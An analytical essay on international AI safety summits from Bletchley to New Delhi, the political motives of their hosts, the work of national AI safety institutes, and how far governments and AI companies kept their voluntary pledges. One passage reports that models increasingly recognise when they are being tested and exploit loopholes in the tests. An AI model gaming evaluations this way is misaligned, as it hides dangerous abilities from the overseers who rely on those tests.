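Coding these texts is less objective than it looks. Abbott and colleagues accept that precision is hard to measure except roughly, and they criticise an earlier scholar for using a four-point scale without explaining what the points meant. The usual safeguard is to have two people code the same text independently and compare their results, but researchers often lack the staff. In Golpayegani's study, one legal researcher did the manual coding. Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher, then asked outside experts to check the findings. A second editor had not yet reviewed AGORA's subject tags for the companies' commitments.

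Even where two coders agree, they may do so by chance, particularly when nearly every score is the same. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each score the 15 cells in the table of summit texts as 14 lows and one middle, but disagree about which cell deserves the middle. They agree on 13 of 15 cells, or 87 percent. If each had placed the middle at random, they would be expected to agree on about 88 percent, so kappa is about −0.07, slightly worse than chance. The scores would be good evidence that the summit texts are weak in general, but not that any one of them is stronger than the others. The claim that the companies' text is stronger has to rest on its wording, which anyone can check.

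### Weak wording and strong effects

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left a text's effects out of their definitions. If a text counted as strong only when states obeyed it, nobody could test whether strong texts produce more obedience. They also left out how much a text demands, since a declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

Abbott and colleagues give an example, from the legal scholar Fred Schauer, of a vague rule that works better than a precise one. Drivers on a road normally go at 50 miles an hour. A 55 mile an hour speed limit changes nothing, but a sign reading "Drive slowly" may bring them down to 40, if they take "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual. A company's risk threshold could fail as the 55 limit does, by being clear but too high to affect what the company does. Abbott and colleagues still expect vague rules to have less influence than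 precise ones in most cases, because people interpret them to suit themselves.

Soft law can be binding in practice, and the text alone may not show this. None of the Japanese documents in Schwab and colleagues' sample is hard law, but an expert they interviewed said that the recipients of a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Companies that want government contracts follow it through the bidding process. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is also formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it puts its licence at risk.

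In both countries the guidance works because the companies need something from the body that wrote it. The governments that signed at Bletchley have no comparable leverage over one another. They have more leverage over the companies, which sell to governments and know that governments can legislate. The companies' text may therefore have had more influence than its low score for obligation suggests.

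## What governments gain from hosting and signing

The summit declarations oblige governments to do very little, yet heads of government keep attending to endorse them, and other countries volunteer to host the next meeting. One reason may be that hosting or attending a summit helps a government politically, whatever the summit achieves.

### Claiming credit and taking positions

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, and asked how they would then spend their time. Two of his answers were credit-claiming and position-taking. Politicians claim credit when they try to convince voters that they personally got the government to do something the voters want. They take a position when they make a public statement that an audience will like, whether or not anything happens afterwards.

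A member of Congress who gets a bridge built in their district can claim credit for it because voters can see it and nobody else had much reason to fight for it. A member who votes for a national clean air law is one of several hundred, so hardly anyone would believe that member had cleaned the air. Supporting clean air still helps the member. Mayhew remarked that nobody could think of a member who got into trouble for voting on the losing side, although members sometimes do for voting on the wrong side.

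The host of an AI summit can both claim credit and take a position. It can claim credit for the event because it organised it, and it takes a position by endorsing the declaration. Almost everybody agrees that AI should be safe and its benefits widely shared, so a leader can endorse those aims without raising a tax or confronting a company. The results are years away, and if a disaster never happens, nobody will know whether the declaration helped to prevent it. A government that only signs gains less. As one of 90 countries on the New Delhi list, it can take a position but can't plausibly claim to have brought about the agreement.

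Mayhew was writing about legislators, few of whom control anything alone. A prime minister with a majority could claim credit for passing an AI law, but hosting a summit makes hardly any enemies because, unlike a law, it doesn't restrain people.

Governments can also earn credit from the announcement itself. In *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) found that Americans responded more to how often their representative announced local spending than to how much money was involved. Voters may respond differently to a summit than to a local grant.

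### Four hosts and their troubles at home

| Host | Moment in domestic politics | What the host announced, besides the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 2023 | Governing party far behind in the polls, election due within 15 months | An AI safety institute and an agreement on testing |
| South Korea, May 2024 | President's party had just lost a parliamentary election | Safety pledges from 16 companies, jointly with Britain |
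| France, February 2025 | No majority in parliament, previous government had fallen in December | €109 billion of planned investment |
| India, February 2026 | Elections due in several large states that spring | More than $200 billion of expected investment |

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, made bold claims for both summits he was involved in. At Bletchley he announced a "landmark agreement" with leading companies on assessing models before and after release, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks*. He added that companies should not "mark their own homework". According to the official record of the session, however, the participants only recognised the importance of working together. Six months later, as co-host at Seoul, he said the companies' pledges set a "precedent for global standards on AI safety", as reported in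 the Jersey Evening Post's *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (2024). He said this the day before he called a general election, which he lost in July.

In his opening remarks at the Seoul summit, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, spoke of deepfakes and the digital divide and called for "digital norms at the global level", according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The speech let him take a position without the support of the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and whose votes he needed to pass a law.

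Emmanuel Macron had a similar problem in France, where the early election he called in 2024 had left no party with a majority. The evening before the Paris summit, he announced on television the €109 billion, much of it from the United Arab Emirates and a Canadian investment firm, and compared it to Stargate, the American data centre project.

South Korea and France had agreed by the end of the Bletchley summit to host the next two, months before voters turned against either president's party. Political weakness at home therefore can't explain why Yoon and Macron agreed to host, though it may explain how they used their summits.

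In New Delhi, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, treated the number of signatures as an achievement. He told reporters that about 60 countries had signed at the previous summit and that more than 70 had already signed at India's, with a day to go. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) also quotes him saying that India is now a trusted partner across several continents, which "reflects the success of our foreign policy". The organisers also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

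### The money in New Delhi

The summary of the Outlook Business article puts infrastructure pledges at the summit at more than $250 billion, but the body gives ₹250 billion, which is less than $3 billion. The dollar figure must be closer to the truth, because Fortune reported that two Indian conglomerates alone pledged $210 billion.

Vaishnaw estimated that India could expect over $200 billion in the next two years. The pledges do not obviously add up to that. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spend evenly, only about $50 billion will arrive in the first two years, a quarter of the minister's estimate. Microsoft's $50 billion, also announced that week, covers the whole developing world until 2030 and includes money it had already committed to India the year before.

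On governance, the same five days produced the declaration and the companies' two voluntary commitments. Fortune reports sums and dates for the biggest investments but no deadline for either commitment. The investment pledges are also non-binding, and a company that drops one will probably face no penalty. But they are easier to check, because somebody can count the data centres in 2035.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank, calls the summit "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Another attendee, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that the official outcome included neither.

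India advertised a summit about spreading the benefits of AI, and investment is a reasonable way to pursue that goal. The summit did fairly well by that standard, and it looks like theater mainly to people who expected it to govern a risk.

### Refusing to sign in Paris

Refusing to sign a non-binding text has about as few consequences as signing it, so refusing is also a way to take a position. Vice President JD Vance presented the American position in Paris three weeks after the Trump administration took office. He told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He was addressing European regulators, but American voters and companies could also hear him.

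Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found too little in it on the practicalities of global governance and the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its concern about national security.

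A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the rest of the G7. That text is no clearer about global governance, and its main subject is the spread of AI rather than national security. If those were Britain's real objections in Paris, they should have applied in New Delhi too. This time, however, the United States was signing. Two summits are too few to prove that Britain was following the United States, and the British government may have decided that staying out had achieved nothing.

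### Why Washington could sign in New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration. Brookings suggests that, because the declaration is voluntary, Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies.

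That makes the two acts consistent, but it doesn't explain why the United States signed in New Delhi and not in Paris, since the Paris statement was also non-binding. The subject and the host probably mattered more. The Paris statement endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the host, France, belongs to the EU, whose technology laws Vance attacked in his speech. The theme in New Delhi was getting AI to more people, and the United States had AI to sell. Kratsios told governments that real sovereignty over AI meant owning and using the best technology, by which he meant American chips, cloud services and models. American officials promoted an export programme that included public finance for buyers and a new "Tech Corps" to help install the products.

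During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supplies. This eased relations between the two countries after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing to sign India's declaration at the same summit would have been awkward, so the United States endorsed it as a courtesy to a customer and ally. The endorsement did not commit the United States to anything it had rejected.

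### The Dumfries House Principles

Governments are not the only hosts. In September 2026 King Charles invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House, a stately home in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private talks, then ran confidential discussions on the wording of ten Dumfries House Principles, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch them. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, government, universities and civil society.

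Accounts differ on who signed, and probably nobody did. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relies on the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. But Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, describes a five-page document with no list of signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) repeats a report that royal sources describe "voluntary support" rather than formal endorsement. The foundation mentions only people who contributed.

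Some of the ten headings are hard to disagree with, such as "prudence at the frontier is common sense", but the details under them are more specific. According to Faisal, a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone or to deny them care or freedom, and companies should protect the entry-level jobs in which young people start out. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) says people should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about their health, education or treatment by the courts.

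No organisation checks whether anyone follows the principles, and ignoring them carries no penalty. This makes them weaker than the White House accord of September 2026, for which officials have at least set deadlines. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding, but the foundation says it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9 still sees some value in them, because campaigners can quote them to a company that removes any route to a human appeal. Quoting them would be easier if the company had signed them.

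The companies gained a royal reception and a chance to talk about values. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said he valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation" (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Critics could cite that remark as a clear example of soft law replacing hard law. But Hassabis also said at the launch that the time left to get the science right was shrinking, and that safety research needed ten times the money and talent (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

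### Is credit the price of attention?

Defenders of the summits can accept most of this and still think the summits worthwhile. Politicians give their time to subjects that earn them credit, and a prime minister may pay attention to a subject as technical as AI risk only if they benefit politically. Leaders who have claimed to be making AI safe also have a reason to follow through, to protect their reputations.

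Recent events in Britain lend some support to the first part of this argument. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that year, told a committee of MPs that he had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. He read out a passage, transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records his call for nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Sunak had set up the institute around the time of his summit, and it was still operating after he and his successor had left office. His bid for credit, if it was one, left a later government of another party with an official source of warnings.

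The attention also had other causes. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, attributes the pressure on Burnham's government partly to reports of AI agents attacking government bodies abroad and to a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, so Burnham might have spoken out even if there had been no institute.

The second part, about reputation, is weaker. Sunak left office eight months after Bletchley, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon less than a year after the Seoul summit. Voters sometimes punish leaders who go back on their word. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) found that Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had made no threat. But few voters could say what Sunak promised at Bletchley, whereas a threat of force is easy to remember.

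A leader can also promise international AI rules while avoiding new legislation at home. At the Labour Party's conference in autumn 2026, Burnham promised a "new global code" for AI under Britain's presidency of the G20. At the same conference his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. This claim let Narayan take a popular position without having to pass a law. He argued that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer interviewed by Tech Policy Press replied that Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who breaches copyright normally risks a lawsuit, not a prohibition.

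Hosts have claimed credit in their own statements, but it is an inference that they held the summits in order to claim it. No official seems to have testified that the purpose was to raise the host's standing with voters, and no published poll or media study appears to show that a summit had that effect. A leader can also both believe in a cause and benefit from it, as Edelman argued about political symbols in general.

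Burnham wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, and has warned that waiting until then would be too slow. Because he has made this goal public, he needs a text that other governments will accept. That gives him less reason to make it demanding, since each demand gives some government a reason to stay out.

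## What governments did after the summits

The few summit promises that an outsider can check are mostly promises to write a report, test models, connect testing bodies or fund a project. Some governments had started this work before they promised it, so delivery alone doesn't show that a summit made a difference.

### The scientific report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support an international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The final version came out in January 2025, almost two weeks before Paris.

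The International AI Safety Report team issued two short updates in late 2025, one of which is described in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February, with contributions from more than 100 experts. People nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, and they make no policy recommendations. The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the first edition covered.

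The report has lost an important supporter, the United States. The country had a representative on the advisory panel for the first edition but is not listed for the second, and Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) notes that it did not back the report. China is still listed. One achievement of Bletchley was getting both countries to support a shared account of the evidence, but their joint support lasted only one edition.

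A reasonable guess is that a similar report would have appeared without the Bletchley summit, but about two years later. Several prominent people in AI were already calling for a body like the UN's climate panel, and the UN later set up its own scientific panel on AI. That panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's interim version.

### Testing in Britain

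Britain's testing programme began before the Bletchley summit. The government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, and the leading companies promised it early access to their models months before the summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute as "an evolution" of the taskforce. The institute kept the taskforce's chair and research team, but in November the government made it permanent and promised to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money.

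The institute's first task was to be ready to test the models due in 2024, according to *Safety Testing*, the British chair's record. It was ready by June 2024, when Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart.

British governments of both main parties have kept funding the AI Security Institute, which has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allocated it £240 million in 2025, which is £80 million a year if the money has to last three years, or £60 million a year if it has to last four.

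A ministry would probably struggle to do some of this work without a body like the AI Security Institute. The institute recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government can use this gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

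Britain already had a team testing models before the Bletchley summit, and very probably would still have had one without it. The summit may have helped to make the team permanent, because Rishi Sunak needed something to announce. He announced the institute a week before the other countries agreed on the declaration, so the declaration cannot have been the cause.

### Testing in the United States

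The United States announced its own AI safety institute on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for its first year, far less than Britain was spending. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

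The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the "tiny" centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Staff were also reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence.

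The White House has become more involved in testing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* in August that it had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but would not release the text. In June, a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

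At Bletchley, the governments in the testing group also planned to share their results with other countries where a model would be used. People use the leading models almost everywhere, so Britain's sharing with the United States covers very little of that plan. The governments could withhold anything they could not share "safely, securely and appropriately", but an American centre that no longer publishes is still moving away from the plan.

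The summit had more influence on countries that had no taskforce. The OECD says the British institute was the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. That is doubtful for the United States, which announced its institute within a week of Britain's, but more plausible for the others, which acted later. Some of them might have set up a testing body without the summit once ChatGPT had made AI a political subject, but it is less likely that so many would have chosen the same kind of body within about fifteen months.

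### The network of institutes

The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records that the leaders at Seoul affirmed the importance of working together on the science of AI safety. In the accompanying declaration, on the UK government's website, they added that they would share good practice by "nurturing networks" between their institutes. The network first met six months later, in November, in San Francisco. Its first members were the EU and nine countries, including Kenya, which had not signed the leaders' statement.

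Its main products so far are joint testing exercises. Members run the same tests on the same model to see whether they get the same results, and they often get different ones. In the first exercise, on a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, small differences in how the testers set up a test affected the scores. Later exercises covered tests in languages other than English and tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This work is useful because two governments cannot agree that a model is dangerous if their tests give different results.

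Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had planned to go further, by sharing evaluation datasets and collaborating on guidelines for safety testing. The network has published lessons about testing methods, but its members have not adopted a common standard that developers must meet. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done with their institutes.

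Some of this cooperation would have happened without the Seoul summit. In April 2024, a month before it, Britain and the United States had agreed to test models together. But Kenya and Singapore would probably have found it harder to join that two-country arrangement than a network their own leaders or neighbours had asked for.

### The missing thresholds

The Seoul ministers had also hoped to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, was firmer, saying in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, "For countries, we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe."

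The governments presented no thresholds at the Paris summit, and the statement they signed there did not mention the plan. They have not agreed on any since. The OECD had consulted experts and the public about thresholds in the summer of 2024, but that consultation did not amount to a proposal from 27 countries and the EU.

The clearest admission comes from India, a signatory at Seoul. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk "are still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". He recommended thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a practical approach, 21 months after ministers at Seoul had said they would work on them.

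Political bad luck explains part of this. British voters removed the government Donelan served in six weeks after the Seoul summit, and South Korea's parliament impeached its president that December. France, the next host, was more interested in investment and public access to AI. None of the three governments had a strong reason to press the others for a draft.

A defender could also say that the science was not ready. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and governments might find it hard to withdraw a mistaken threshold. But the ministers had aimed only for proposals, so they could have published a rough draft with its uncertainties marked, as Bengio's team did with the interim report. Without a shared threshold, each company has set its own.

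### Paris and New Delhi

Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, is the most prominent project from the Paris summit with financial backing. France launched it with several other governments, charities and companies, which announced an initial $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Much of the money was never meant to come from governments, and DFRLab counts philanthropic commitments as the summit's practical result. The foundation has appointed a chief executive, but it is unclear how much of the $400 million has arrived or how close the founders are to raising $2.5 billion.

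The signatories in Paris also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency would run. The agency opened it in April 2025, two months after the summit. It had held a conference on energy and AI before the summit and was already writing a long report on the subject, so it would probably have published the same data anyway. The signatories also wanted a network of observatories on AI and jobs, but the status of that network is unclear.

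Ten months after the New Delhi summit, it is unclear which of its four voluntary projects are working. DFRLab noted in March that the summit's declaration contained no shared research agenda, which leaves the planned network of scientific institutions without an obvious first task.

The Global Government Forum reports that governments and companies that joined the separate commitment on under-represented languages are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise, with "flexibility" in the tools and methods they choose. Almost any work on language testing would fit that description, including work an Indian ministry or a company had already planned.

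The "commons" for sharing examples of AI use is meant to help a health ministry in one country copy what worked in another, so good evidence of success would be a ministry that has done this. A working website would be weak evidence for projects like these. Ten months is a short time for a ministry to copy another's work. The British institute tested its first unreleased model within about eight months, but it had inherited a team.

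### The record so far

| Summit | What governments said they would do | What followed | Likely without the summit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Support a scientific report | Interim version in 2024, full editions in 2025 and 2026 | Yes, but perhaps two years later | Delivered |
| Bletchley | Build their own capacity to test models | Institutes in Britain, the United States and several other countries | Yes in Britain, less likely elsewhere | Delivered, though the American centre is now weak |
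| Bletchley | Share test results and develop common standards | Some sharing between Britain and the United States, no common standard | Partly | Partly delivered |
| Seoul | Link the institutes in a network | Network since November 2024, joint tests | Partly | Delivered |
| Seoul | Collaborate on safety testing guidelines | Published lessons about method | Partly | Partly delivered |
| Seoul | Develop proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | No agreed proposals | No | Not delivered |
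| Paris | Fund AI in the public interest | Foundation exists, payments unclear | Unclear | Partly delivered |
| Paris | Observatory on AI and energy | Opened in April 2025 | Yes | Delivered |
| Paris | Network of observatories on AI and jobs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New Delhi | Four voluntary projects | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New Delhi | Test AI in under-represented languages | Unclear | Some of it | Unclear |

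The verdicts depend on how much each government promised. If the Bletchley governments had promised to test every frontier model before release, the verdict on testing would be much worse. The British government encouraged that stricter reading. A week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a minister listed "a joint agreement" that frontier models would be tested before and after release, which went further than the official record.

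### Why some pledges were kept

In most cases where governments kept their commitments, one person or organisation had the job and the means to do it. Bengio had a commission from the British government, a secretariat and a summit to publish for. The British institute had staff, money and a first set of models to test. The International Energy Agency already employed people who collected data on power stations. Nobody was in charge of thresholds, although writing a proposal would have cost far less than running an institute.

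The American centre also had a task, but it has been easy to neglect because no statute requires it to exist, its budget was small from the start, and a new administration could change its name and purpose within months. Britain's institute has no statute either, but it has had multi-year funding and ministers who found it useful. It could decline in the same way if a future government lost interest.

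A rival explanation, consistent with Downs and colleagues' work on treaties, is that governments kept the pledges that were easy to keep. A report without recommendations restrains nobody, and neither does an observatory. A threshold does, because once governments have agreed that a certain ability is too dangerous, they have to explain themselves when a company in their country releases a model that has it.

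The hardest pledge, to set thresholds, was also the only one that nobody was responsible for carrying out, so the record does not show which of these explains why it went unmet. The two may be connected, since a government that does not want a result can avoid it by putting nobody in charge. Governments could easily test this by asking the network of institutes to draft thresholds by a fixed date. If they refused to ask, that would show that the lack of someone in charge was not the real obstacle.

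Chatham House argues instead that progress comes from small expert gatherings rather than crowded summits. It cites the scientific report as a model, because scientists from rival countries can trust its findings more easily than they trust each other's governments. But the report came out of the Bletchley summit, which was small by later standards, with 28 countries and one subject. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million visitors in New Delhi. Perhaps a summit can start work like this when its participants already roughly agree on what they came to discuss.

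### Lasting institutions or better scenery?

Defenders of the summits can point to the institutes as a lasting result. Before 2023 hardly any government could examine a frontier model for itself, so ministers had to take AI companies at their word, much as Edelman's electricity customers had to trust the regulator. The British government now has staff who can check what the companies say, and it listens to them at least some of the time. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was one of the bodies that issued *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026), and the government published the institute's letter of warning to Andy Burnham (AI Security Institute, 2026) the day after it was written.

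Testing can also lead a company to change its product even when the tester has no legal power to require it. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

Critics can answer that the institutes were designed to be harmless to the companies. The British government wrote in the founding paper that its institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. The institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Its existence also helps ministers who would rather not legislate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that Britain set up the institute to monitor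 risks but chose not to regulate the development of frontier AI. They are sympathetic to the institute but still want a regulator alongside it. By October 2026, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose.

The tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A company that tells the public a government has tested its model may therefore offer more reassurance than the test justifies.

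Whether an institute is theater depends a good deal on whether it publishes its findings. The British institute publishes research that companies may not welcome and warns ministers in public letters. This puts a little pressure on developers and gives campaigners for a law better evidence than they had before. The same was arguably once true of the American centre. Now that it has stopped publishing, outsiders know that it tests models but not what it finds, which is close to what Edelman meant by reassurance.

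OpenAI's quick repair is encouraging, but the company gave up very little to make it. A harder test would be a dangerous flaw that took months to fix while a competitor was about to release its own model. An institute could advise the company to wait, but the company would be free to ignore the advice.

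## Did AI companies do what they promised?

The companies that signed the White House commitments did not have to report what they did afterwards, and the government set up no way to check. In the first comprehensive outside check, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed between July 2023 and July 2024, and found public evidence that the average company had done 53 percent of what it promised.

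### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. Three of them cover the promise to protect unreleased model weights: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. They scored each indicator one if they found enough evidence and zero if they did not.

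OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it signed a year after the first group and had only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored much higher on some promises than on others. The average score was 92 percent for watermarks and other ways of marking AI content, 34 percent for helping outsiders report vulnerabilities, and 17 percent for protecting model weights. (One passage of the study gives 22.9 percent for weights, but the individual scores average 17.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

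The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. If each gave ones about as often as they appear in the final scores, the two would have agreed half the time by chance, which puts Cohen's kappa at about 0.5, only moderate agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, since careful readers can differ on what counts as "advancing privacy".

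The total score also counts some promises more than others. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and only three cover the security of model weights, so a company with good documentation can score well without explaining how it protects them.

### What a zero means

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some may have done nothing, and others may have kept their measures private for security reasons. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some signatories also have few weights of their own to protect because they mostly build products on other developers' models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so a company can evidently disclose some information about its security without helping thieves.

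A score of one can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI content, but several make no audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, but companies would do this anyway to market their models.

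The study cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues' automated searches covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", so a company could earn a point for something it did months before signing. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect like the one von Stein described at the IMF.

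### Who published a safety framework

The companies' main promise at Seoul is easier to check, because each had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty failed to publish one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives the names in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

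| | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung Electronics | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised the practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the most recent check, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework by then, 16 months after the deadline.

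Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published safety frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft. Because these releases clustered just before the deadline, it very probably led several companies to finish a document, or at least to finish it sooner. The total had reached twelve by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), and it was still twelve in December. Missing the deadline had so few consequences that the other companies apparently felt no need to catch up.

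The other companies had different reasons or excuses. Inflection lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and the commitments cover only frontier models, which it could not keep building. Mistral, however, was still developing new models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked it last of the nine companies and wrote that its leaders downplay the risks of frontier AI.

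None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework. Chinese law already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but Zhang and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophic risk. A company can therefore comply with them without doing what it promised at Seoul.

### What the frameworks contain

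SaferAI, a risk management non-profit, assessed the twelve published frameworks in December 2025. It scored them on how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and assigns responsibility for risks. The 65 weighted criteria were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the twelve. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, and even Anthropic could gain 20 points. The remaining 46 percent is for things that none of the companies does yet.

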